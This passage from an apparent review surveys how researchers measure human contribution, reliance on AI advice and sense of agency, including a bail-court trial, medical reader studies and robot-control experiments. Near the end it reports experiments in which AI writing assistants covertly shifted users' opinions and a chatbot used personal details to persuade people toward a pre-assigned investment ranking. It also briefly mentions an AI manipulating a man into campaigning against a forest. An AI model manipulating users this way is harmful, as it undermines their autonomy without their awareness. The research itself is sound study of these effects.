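In the second experiment, 30 students all did the hard version with two strong classifiers. One had a cutoff that suited the students' payoffs. The other had an extremely cautious cutoff, so it missed almost no defective items but flagged 65% of the intact ones.

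Each condition has three figures to compare: the share the model predicted, the share computed from students' choices, and students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
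| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation was 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured share and felt contribution. Both are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated from six condition averages, so it shows little about individual students, and two of the six conditions are the same set-up run twice. A correlation also doesn't measure whether one set of values is consistently higher than the other, so it could be 0.98 even though a predicted share of 12% was measured at 46%.

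The model got the order nearly right, including the less obvious prediction that people would contribute more alongside a strong classifier if its priorities differed from theirs. But the students were mostly engineering undergraduates who got immediate feedback on a simple task, while a loan officer may wait years to find out whether she was right. The model's predictions are also based on abilities, payoffs and how common defects are. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer have since adapted the model to allow for how the automation's role is presented to users.

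The large error in both experiments came from weak students with a strong classifier, who overruled it too often. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the classifier's 2.3, so they would have scored better by copying the coloured square. By the measure, they contributed almost four times as much as they should have, and the excess made the decisions worse.

Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, because the students adjusted their cutoffs to the classifier less than they should have. That explanation fits earlier research on aided detection, but these students also rated their own ability lower than the strong students did, and rated the strong classifier above the weak one. They may have known whether they or the classifier was better and still not adjusted enough. Inconsistent answers would also have raised their measured share, since the formula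 counts carelessness as human contribution.

How much people felt they contributed depended most on how good they thought the classifier was. In the first experiment, perceived classifier quality accounted for half of the indirect effect of the experimental conditions on felt contribution, and the students' measured share of the decision accounted for a little over a quarter.

### One past decision

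The share is an average over many decisions made under stable conditions, so it can't be used to measure how much an officer contributed to one bad loan. Douer and Meyer discussed this problem in 2023, using the Swiss bank UBS as an example. UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk system, and senior executives resigned. But such systems produce many false alarms, so ignoring the warning may have been sensible at the time.

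For repeated use of a system, their retrospective measure is the same entropy share, computed from past records. For a single event they offer two new ones. The first concerns information. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: $p_S$, from the system's information alone; $p_H$, from the person's own information alone; and $p$, from combining both rationally. The human share is

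$$\frac{D(p, p_S)}{D(p, p_S) + D(p, p_H)}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The closer the combined estimate lies to the person's own, the larger the person's share.

The second measure is how reasonable the action was. If $U$ is the expected payoff of an action given all the information available, the score is

$$e^{\,U(\text{chosen}) - U(\text{best})}$$

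which is 1 for the best available action and falls towards 0 as the chosen one gets worse.

Their worked example can be read as a fraud alert. The system flags a transaction, and the flag alone would put the probability of fraud at 72%. The employee has strong evidence that the transaction is innocent, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, which is much closer to the employee's estimate, so the human share of the information is 79%. Dismissing the alert has an expected payoff of 7.6 points and acting on it −8.4, so dismissal scores 1 for reasonableness. The employee made the right decision on the evidence, even though the transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

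These measures deal with some of the earlier objections. The careful officer no longer gets 0. If her evidence and the AI's point equally strongly to the same answer, her share is 0.5. An officer who never opened the file has no evidence of his own about the applicant, so his share is 0, provided investigators can establish what he read. The contrarian will usually score low on reasonableness if the AI is good.

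Only a series of decisions would reveal that a person was choosing by tossing a coin. The information measure describes what a rational person would have concluded from the evidence, whether or not the coin-tosser considered it, and his action gets the full score whenever the coin lands on the better option. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that investigators usually see what people did, not the probabilities they had in mind.

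Another defect of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the payoff units. If the chosen action is worth 10 cents less than the best one, the score is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, when payoffs are in dollars, but $e^{-10}$, or practically zero, when they are in cents. Anyone using the score to judge an employee would first have to justify the scale.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use an explicit causal model to assign responsibility for mistakes. They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If a person working without the AI would not have made the same mistake, it was avoidable, and responsibility falls on the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. If a person would have made it anyway, the human is responsible if the AI passed the case on. If the AI decided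 the case itself, responsibility stays with the AI and the designers, because Qi and colleagues hold that the AI should have considered asking for help, even though asking would have changed nothing.

That last rule is about blame and has little to do with who controlled the outcome. But the entropy share leaves out what the person would have done without the AI. Knowing that would distinguish the careful officer from the one who never opens a file. For a single past loan, nobody can rerun the officer's decision with the system switched off, so the answer depends on how well investigators can model her judgement.

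## How advice changes decisions

Researchers who study reliance can find out what a person would have decided without the AI by recording the person's answer before showing the advice, or by randomly choosing whether to show the advice in each case.

Reliance means actually following a system's advice, rather than saying one trusts it. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

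### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. It is easy to compute, but it also counts cases in which the person had already reached the same answer alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses this problem.

The switch fraction avoids this by looking only at cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and measuring how often they then adopted its answer. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

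$$\frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a loan officer first estimates the risk of default at 20%, the AI estimates 30%, and she settles on 26%, her weight on the AI's advice is 0.6, because she moved 6 of the 10 percentage points toward its estimate.

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one raises an officer's switch fraction as much as correcting a mistake does.

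### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed a way to measure it that uses two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions, which amount to:

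$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose an officer judges 100 loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's advice:

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Files | After seeing the advice |
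|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 answers |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 4 answers |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 answers |

Her RAIR is 15/20, or 0.75, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. She switches to the AI's answer in 21 of 30 disagreements, and her final answers match the AI's on 91 files. She gets 70 files right alone and 79 with advice, while the AI gets 80.

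An older method counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person first thought. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 10 used it. By this method, the officer over-relied on 16 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, although in 10 of those cases she had made the same mistake without help. Only the other six fit the usual meaning of automation bias, which is making a mistake because a machine misled you. The counts don't show why she switched to the AI's answer in those six cases. She may have overrated the AI or been short of time, like the Polish clerks.

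Both rates are necessary because either one is easy to maximise alone. Someone who always switches has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. If a person switches at random in 70% of disagreements, the expected rates are 0.70 and 0.30. The expected rates add up to 1 whenever switching is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The officer accepted 75% of the right advice that contradicted her and 60% of the wrong advice, so her rates add up to 1.15 (0.75 + 0.40). With only 30 disagreements, the excess over 1 could easily be due to chance.

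Researchers who report only one rate can therefore mistake a greater willingness to switch for better judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more willing to accept correct advice, raising RAIR compared with explanations based on input features. But they also made people more willing to accept wrong advice, lowering RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

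If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a combined score for appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on following advice also didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score isn't evidence that people got better at telling them apart.

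### What asking for a first answer does

Computing RAIR or RSR requires the answer a person gives before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review recorded one. But asking for this first answer may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Lai and colleagues noted that it can make people deliberate more. It may also lead people to defend the answer they gave.

Designers use this effect deliberately when they make people answer before seeing the advice. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. If so, a study that asks for a first answer would underestimate how much advice people accept, right or wrong, when a system shows it immediately. An experimenter could check this by randomly assigning people to answer first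 or to see the advice immediately, then comparing how often their final answers match the AI's.

When people answer again after seeing advice, they also get a second look at the case. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies in which clinicians answered before and after advice. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video again with the AI's markings on it, so they could have noticed something new without following the AI. In the knee MRI study, radiologists changed 6% of their answers, but only about half of those changes (3% of all answers) matched the AI's answer. Some of the other changes may have been second thoughts that had little to do with the advice.

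### A trial in a bail court

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how advice affected real decisions without asking anyone for a first answer. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether an arrested person can be released on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or must deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information to recommend one of the two options.

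*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was essentially random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

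Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, one for each arrested person, with a year of follow-up. The scores seemed to have almost no effect in this analysis. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the scores and 705 of 948 with them. Imai and colleagues found some suggestive evidence that the scores led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men, but little overall change in decisions or in what people did after release.

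Using slightly updated data from the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the tool's recommendation:

| How the judge departed from the recommendation | Without seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond instead of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail instead of signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
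| Total | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation reduced departures from it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Lenient and harsh departures both became rarer, and their effects on the number of signature bonds almost cancelled out, so counting only the bonds would have missed the recommendation's influence.

These figures also show that the agreement fraction is a poor measure of reliance. The judge's decisions matched 75.5% of the recommendations when the judge saw them and 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

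The 5.6 points are a net average, so they don't show which decisions the advice changed. The true influence could also be larger, because a judge who regularly saw the scores could have learned what led to a worse score and applied that to other cases, which would have made the two groups more alike.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers can't tell whether the judge's decisions got better without knowing how each person would have behaved on a signature bond. For the risk of missing court, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, and demanding cash from someone who would have appeared without it. Court records show the first error but not the second, because nobody saw how people who had to post cash, whether they stayed in jail or paid and went home, would have behaved on a signature bond. This is the selective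 labels problem, which banks also face with the applicants they refuse.

Random assignment solves it for comparing decisions with and without advice. Consider everyone who would appear in court if given a signature bond. The judge gives some of them one, and the court can count these people. The judge wrongly demands cash from the rest, whom nobody can identify. But apart from chance, both halves of the trial contain the same share of people who would appear. If the judge gives signature bonds to two percentage points more of them in one half, the hidden error must be two points lower there. The unknown total cancels out, leaving

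$$\Delta\,\text{error} = \Delta P(\text{signature bond, misses court}) - \Delta P(\text{signature bond, appears})$$

where $\Delta$ is the figure with the scores minus the figure without them.

The counts in the first analysis are enough to estimate how the scores changed the judge's error rate. With the scores, 221 of 948 people got a signature bond and missed court, and 484 got one and appeared. Without the scores, the counts were 218 and 487 of 943. The estimated error rate is 0.8 percentage points higher with the scores, a difference chance could easily explain. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

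The calculation assumes that the scores affect people only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told someone that the tool had rated them high-risk and this made them more careful to turn up in court.

Evaluating the tool alone is harder because it never made the decisions. When the judge demanded cash and the tool recommended a signature bond, nobody knows which was right. This happened in 89 of the 943 cases decided without the scores. Researchers can still set limits on the tool's error rate by assuming first that all of these people would have appeared in court, then that none would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the tightest limits the data allow and found that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judge for missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash for too many people who would have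 caused no problem.

Imai and colleagues had used principal stratification, which groups people by how they would behave under each possible decision. For example, one group might miss court only if the judge were lenient. The method can estimate whether the scores help with people whose behaviour depends on the judge's strictness, but it needs further assumptions about behaviour nobody observed. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid those assumptions by considering only what people would do on a signature bond.

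### Influence in four medical studies

RAIR and RSR use only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. For the loan officer, that leaves out 70 of 100 files. Advice could still affect her on those files by making her more confident in an answer she already had.

Campagner and colleagues wanted measures that cover such effects. Their four studies involved 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals reading ECGs, 7 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees watching endoscopy videos. Campagner and colleagues report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but these samples add up to 314 clinicians. The X-ray study used a trained model, and the others used simulated AI.

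Their influence index is the change in agreement with the AI between the first answer and the final one. They adjust agreement for chance, so that 0 is the level expected from unrelated answers and 1 is perfect agreement. If the loan officer and the AI each approve about half the files, her adjusted agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.82, so the index is 0.42.

They also measure automation bias as an odds ratio. Let $a$ be the number of right answers that people gave up for the AI's wrong ones, $b$ the number of right answers they kept against its advice, and $N$ the number of all cases:

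$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{a/(N-a)}{b/(N-b)}$$

The loan officer has $a = 6$ and $b = 4$, which gives 1.53. A value above 1 means wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it. Self-anchoring bias is the same ratio for right advice. It compares the wrong answers she kept with those she corrected, and hers is 0.30.

| Study | Final agreement with AI | Influence index | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
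|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-ray | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ECG | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

Clinicians ended up agreeing with the AI almost equally often in the X-ray and MRI studies, but it influenced the orthopaedists in the X-ray study far more than the radiologists in the MRI study. When the radiologists agreed with the AI, it was mostly because they had already given the same answer, and they usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. In all four studies, clinicians resisted wrong advice at least as often as it misled them. Ignoring good advice was the more common failure in the MRI and endoscopy studies, although much of the attention in this field goes to automation bias.

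The influence index for the Dane County counts is 0.13, the same as in the endoscopy study. The court's figure is easier to interpret because random assignment rules out second thoughts as an explanation and nobody had to commit to an answer first.

Some of the medical figures are unreliable. The highest index comes from seven people reading 12 images each. In the MRI study, the overall index is zero even though it is positive in every subgroup, which suggests the calculations are inconsistent. High self-anchoring appears in nearly all of those subgroups, so the general finding that radiologists resist advice is more reliable than the exact values.

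The two bias measures add less to RAIR and RSR than they seem to. When $a$ and $b$ are small compared with $N$, automation bias is close to $(1 - \text{RSR})/\text{RSR}$, which is 1.5 for the loan officer. (The paper says that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but under the printed formula it equals 1 when RSR is 0.5.) The influence index does add information, because advice can change many decisions in one group and hardly any in another with the same RAIR and RSR, depending on how often people initially disagree with the AI.

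Campagner and colleagues include confidence in a measure called appropriate influence. The score rises when the final answer is right even though the person or the AI was wrong at first. It also rises when people grow more confident in a right answer they share with the AI, or less confident in a wrong one. They then compare the total with what chance would produce. The result was slightly positive for ECGs and negative in the other three studies, down to −0.59 for MRI, which they interpret as reliance worse than chance.

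That interpretation is doubtful because, in their model of chance, confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability. A radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis and stays certain after seeing that the AI agrees gets no credit. Enough cases like this would give even a group of excellent radiologists a negative score.

The influence of advice also depended on who received it. In the ECG study, novices who saw advice without an explanation changed their answer in about one case in four, always to match the AI. Experts did so in fewer than one in ten. Since 20 of the 22 studies in the review of appropriate reliance used novices, their results may exaggerate how easily advice sways professionals.

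### When following wrong advice is not a mistake

The AI was right in 20 of its 30 disagreements with the loan officer. If she can't tell which 20, her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then get 80 files right instead of 79, but her RSR would fall to 0, and a researcher might report ten cases of automation bias.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers often call decisions flawed without giving participants enough information to make better ones. Like Douer and Meyer's reasonableness score, their standard judges a decision by what the person could know at the time. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

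$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown outcome, $q(\theta)$ is its probability given the information provided, and $S$ is the score for taking action $a$ when that outcome occurs. Participants can find the best action only if they know the options, the possible outcomes and the scoring, and have enough information to work out the probabilities.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. They lose 50 cents for booking a delayed flight or rejecting a punctual one. They see the model's "confidence", but its description doesn't make clear what the probability refers to. The imaginary researchers find that participants who receive explanations follow wrong advice more often, and conclude that explanations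 cause over-reliance.

Whether participants should heed a warning depends on the missing figure. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is right 80% of the time and participants should heed it. If one flight in ten is delayed, a warning is right only 31% of the time, because most warnings concern punctual flights, and participants should book anyway.

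Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from the review by Lai and colleagues. Of these, 39 involved decisions that researchers could score against a true outcome, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of those gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Four reported too little to tell. Two of the three authors coded the studies, mostly dividing them up and discussing the hard cases, so other readers might classify a few differently, but the total would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

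Sufficient information also helps researchers find out what went wrong. A loan officer might not know how common default is, misread the AI's display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or reach the right probability and then choose the wrong action. Hullman and colleagues treat these as separate sources of loss. Clearer displays might prevent the misreading but not the wrong choice of action, and RSR would combine all four.

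Hullman and colleagues argue that leaving payoffs out of an experiment doesn't recreate real motives. They are answering the objection that exact probabilities and payoffs make an experiment less realistic, because real decisions are vague. A traveller who must reach an important event has reasons to study a flight carefully that a paid participant lacks. When the task is vague, each participant has to guess the goal, and differences between their guesses can look like differences in judgement.

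Another reply is that people can use what they already know about flights or loans. Hullman and colleagues object that the researcher is then also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match a particular dataset. They suggest asking people for their own prediction before showing the advice, and defining the task as a choice between that prediction and the advice. This brings back the possible side effects of asking for a first answer.

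Their standard is a benchmark for measuring how far people fall short of perfect rationality, not a requirement that they be perfectly rational. Researchers who prefer another benchmark can defend it. The criticism doesn't invalidate every underspecified experiment. If researchers assign the AI's help at random and decisions become more accurate, they can still conclude that the AI helped, but not that people without it decided badly given what they knew.

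RAIR and RSR are still useful for measuring how a person and an AI system perform together. A hospital has good reason to count how often wrong advice leads doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis, even if every doctor acted sensibly, because patients are harmed either way. To blame a doctor, the hospital would also need to show that the doctor had enough information to reject the advice.

The Dane County trial mostly avoids the problem because its main results compare decisions made with and without the scores. The trial does not show that the judge was wrong to reject a particular recommendation. The simple error rate counts a missed court date and unnecessary cash bail as equally bad. But the judge was legally required to consider the risks of missed court dates and new crimes along with other factors, such as ties to the community. A judge who thought unnecessary cash bail was worse than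 a missed court date could have had good reason to overrule the tool, even for someone who then missed court.

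## Feeling in control

A court's or bank's records can show how much advice changed someone's decisions, but not whether the person felt in charge of those decisions. Psychologists call that feeling the sense of agency. Researchers measure it by asking people about it or by inferring it from how people judge very short time intervals.

The feeling of control can be mistaken, as the muscle-stimulation studies showed. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides. An experimenter stood behind them and put his own arms through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard an instruction just before each movement.

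### Asking people

Researchers often start with the Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal, Oren and colleagues introduced in 2017. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else". These statements are about life in general, so researchers adapt them to particular systems. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) used six statements based on the scale to ask how people would feel about different household robots. The statements covered control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility.

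Other questionnaires come from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. They measure whether people feel they act willingly, using statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" and "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". The man whom an AI manipulated into campaigning against a forest could sincerely agree with both statements.

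Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza knew of no validated scale for decision support, so in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* they wrote 22 statements for clinicians who make diagnoses with AI. Nine are about influence, such as whether the system tried to steer the clinician. Seven are about ownership ("I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own"), and six are about responsibility.

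The new scale still needs validation, and some of its statements are about the clinician's decisions rather than feelings. One is "Even without the system's recommendations, I would have reached essentially the same decisions." This is a claim about what would have happened, and a researcher can check it by recording the clinician's answer before the advice appears. Another statement is that the system's information influenced the clinician's decisions. A clinician who sensibly dropped a wrong diagnosis because of that information should agree, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control.

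Results can depend on which feeling a study measures. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a fictional negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. They randomly assigned people to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with one of two interfaces that organised the AI's analysis under headings that professional negotiators use. Afterwards, participants rated their control over the process and their ownership of the result on seven-point scales.

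Average ratings of control were between 5.04 and 5.12 in all four groups. Ratings of ownership were lower with AI than without ($g = -0.42$), and lower with the two structured interfaces than with the chatbot ($g = -0.23$). A study that measured the sense of agency only by asking about control would have missed this loss. Completion rates differed between the groups among the 1,712 people who entered the study, so dropouts may have affected both results.

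### Judging a fraction of a second

People may answer a questionnaire by working out what they must have felt. Researchers try to avoid this by measuring intentional binding, the tendency to judge a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported this tendency in 2002, and many researchers have since treated the size of the error as a measure of the sense of agency.

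There are two main procedures. In one, a person watches a hand move quickly around a clock face, presses a key and hears a tone a moment later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In the other, called interval estimation, they estimate the gap between the key press and the tone in milliseconds. The clock procedure shows which of the two events seemed to shift, but it takes longer and is hard to combine with a task that people have to watch.

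Didion and colleagues used interval estimation to study what happens when a computer carries out a person's instruction. Their first experiment ran online, and they analysed data from 35 people. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said a direction and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in half of the trials, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Each gap lasted less than three-quarters of a second.

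The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, used a simple game. Participants pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved, winning or losing ten points. They also rated how much they had caused the movement, from 0 to 4.

| | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to voice | Judged relatively short | Judged relatively short |
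| Voice to movement | No binding detected | No binding detected |
| Rating of having caused the movement | Mostly high | Mostly low |

Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the final result. Yet when people could choose the direction, they judged afterwards that they had caused the movement. The ratings therefore reflected a real difference in control that did not show up in the time estimates.

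The conclusion about the final result is less secure. Didion and colleagues analysed what remained of each error after removing the effect of the gap's true length. These remainders average about zero over the whole experiment, so if the average for one gap is below zero, the average for another must be above it. In the game, the averages were −42 milliseconds for the first gap and +31 for the second. This shows that people judged the first gap as shorter relative to the second, but not that binding was absent from the second. Didion and colleagues say that the raw errors showed a similar pattern. But the first gap ran from a key press to a sound and the second from a sound to a movement, which could affect people's estimates without any difference in agency.

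A more general objection is that binding may reflect a belief about cause and effect. Buehner (2012) found that people also judged a gap as shorter when they watched a machine cause the effect. This suggests that binding can occur even when people take no action they could feel in control of.

The method also works poorly for decisions that take minutes. A loan officer may spend ten minutes on a file and learn years later whether the borrower repaid. A researcher could ask her to estimate the gap between clicking "refuse" and hearing a confirmation tone, but this would at best measure her feeling of control over the click. A Polish job-centre clerk who clicked "accept" without reading the file might show as much binding as one who had read it.

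### When a robot does more of the work

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested whether better performance comes at the expense of the feeling of control. In their study, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The arm's direction was a mixture of two commands:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha \, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

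When $\alpha = 0$, the arm went where the person pointed the joystick. When $\alpha = 1$, the robot chose the direction, although the person still set the speed and could stop the arm by releasing the joystick.

Each person rated five grasps, one at each of five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, without knowing the value. For each grasp, they scored four statements on a five-point scale, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". As the robot's share rose, the ratings fell and the arm took a shorter path. Across the 120 grasps, the correlation between the average rating and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer, less efficient path.

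The study's design made much of the gain in performance inevitable. The robot was given the target object and headed straight for it, and Collier and colleagues measured performance by the length of the path. A robot that had to guess the person's goal might have performed worse as its share of control grew. The lower ratings reflected a real loss of control over the direction. The 120 grasps came from only 24 people, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent results would.

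The trade-off wasn't strict. On some grasps where the robot had a large share of control, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's rating was still above neutral. Collier and colleagues also cite other studies in which more automation strengthened the sense of agency.

They suggest monitoring the feeling of control during use by measuring the angle between the direction of the joystick and the direction in which the robot arm moves. Larger angles were associated with lower ratings. But if someone points the joystick where the robot is already going, the angle is zero even when the robot ignores the joystick's direction. The angle therefore measures agreement rather than influence, which is also the problem with the unique human contribution.

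In a separate test, participants could set the robot's share of control with a dial. The average setting was at or near one half in 54% of 192 grasps. This is weak evidence of how much control people want, because the dial started at one half and people didn't move it during two-thirds of the grasps.

Yang and colleagues' survey suggests that who directs a robot may matter more than whether it acts by itself. They asked 21 people to imagine four robots and rate their sense of agency with each on a five-point scale. The figures below are the differences that their statistical model gives, compared with a robot that the user steers by remote control:

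| Robot | Difference in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| Acts by itself after the user has taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts by itself on the manufacturer's program | −1.88 |
| An outside professional steers it | −2.00 |

The robot that users trained themselves preserved much more of the feeling of control than the one that an outsider steered, even though the trained robot acted on its own. But in its description, the user could also take over with a controller, which may account for some of the difference. The survey respondents did not use any of the robots.

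### Controls and assistants that do nothing

A placebo control is a version of the system in which the feature being tested has no effect. If people feel as much in control with a dummy setting as with a working one, their ratings reflect the presence of the setting and not what it does.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random. Satisfaction isn't the same as feeling in control, but the result shows that satisfied users aren't evidence that a company's controls work.

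The same thing could happen in a bank. Suppose a lender gives its loan officers a slider for how much weight the model puts on income. The recommendations differ from file to file anyway, so an officer would struggle to notice if the slider did nothing. An override button is easier to check because she can see whether the bank carried out her decision.

Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, analysed an experiment in which the AI assistant was a placebo. In a card game, 27 people turned over cards to win points until they hit a losing card. They played once after being told that an AI system would monitor their brain activity and play inaudible sounds to help them choose cards, and once after being told that it was off. The system did not exist, and the researchers had fixed when the losing cards would appear. Afterwards, 14 participants said they had fully believed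 in the system and 11 reported minor suspicions.

Villa and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that merely believing in AI help weakened the sense of agency. They inferred how much control participants felt from the strength of alpha and low beta brain waves, rather than asking them. These waves were slightly stronger when participants thought they had help, but they report in their discussion that the waves were weaker. One of the earlier studies they rely on linked stronger waves to a stronger sense of agency, which would reverse their conclusion. Winning or losing a card also changed the waves six to eleven times as much as believing in AI help did.

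The evidence that participants felt the sham assistant had helped them is weak too. Their average agreement that it had improved their performance was 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7. Villa and colleagues report this as significantly above the "indecisive value", which they set at 3, but the middle of the scale is 4.

### Influence without a change in ratings

People can also make the opposite mistake and not notice when a system changes their mind. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant built to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions people gave in their posts and in a survey afterwards, and most people didn't notice its slant. In follow-up experiments on other social issues, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues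 again found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Warning people about the bias didn't prevent this.

These writers typed or accepted every word, so they could reasonably have felt in control of the text. But they would have been wrong to infer that the assistant had not changed their opinions.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found a different mismatch in an experiment on investment advice. They asked 240 people with some experience of the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI chatbot and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for in advance, without regard to the participant's views.

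For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. Independently of this, it matched its style to the personalities of half of the participants. The order of the arguments and the evidence about the companies stayed the same.

| | Without personal arguments | With personal arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
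| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
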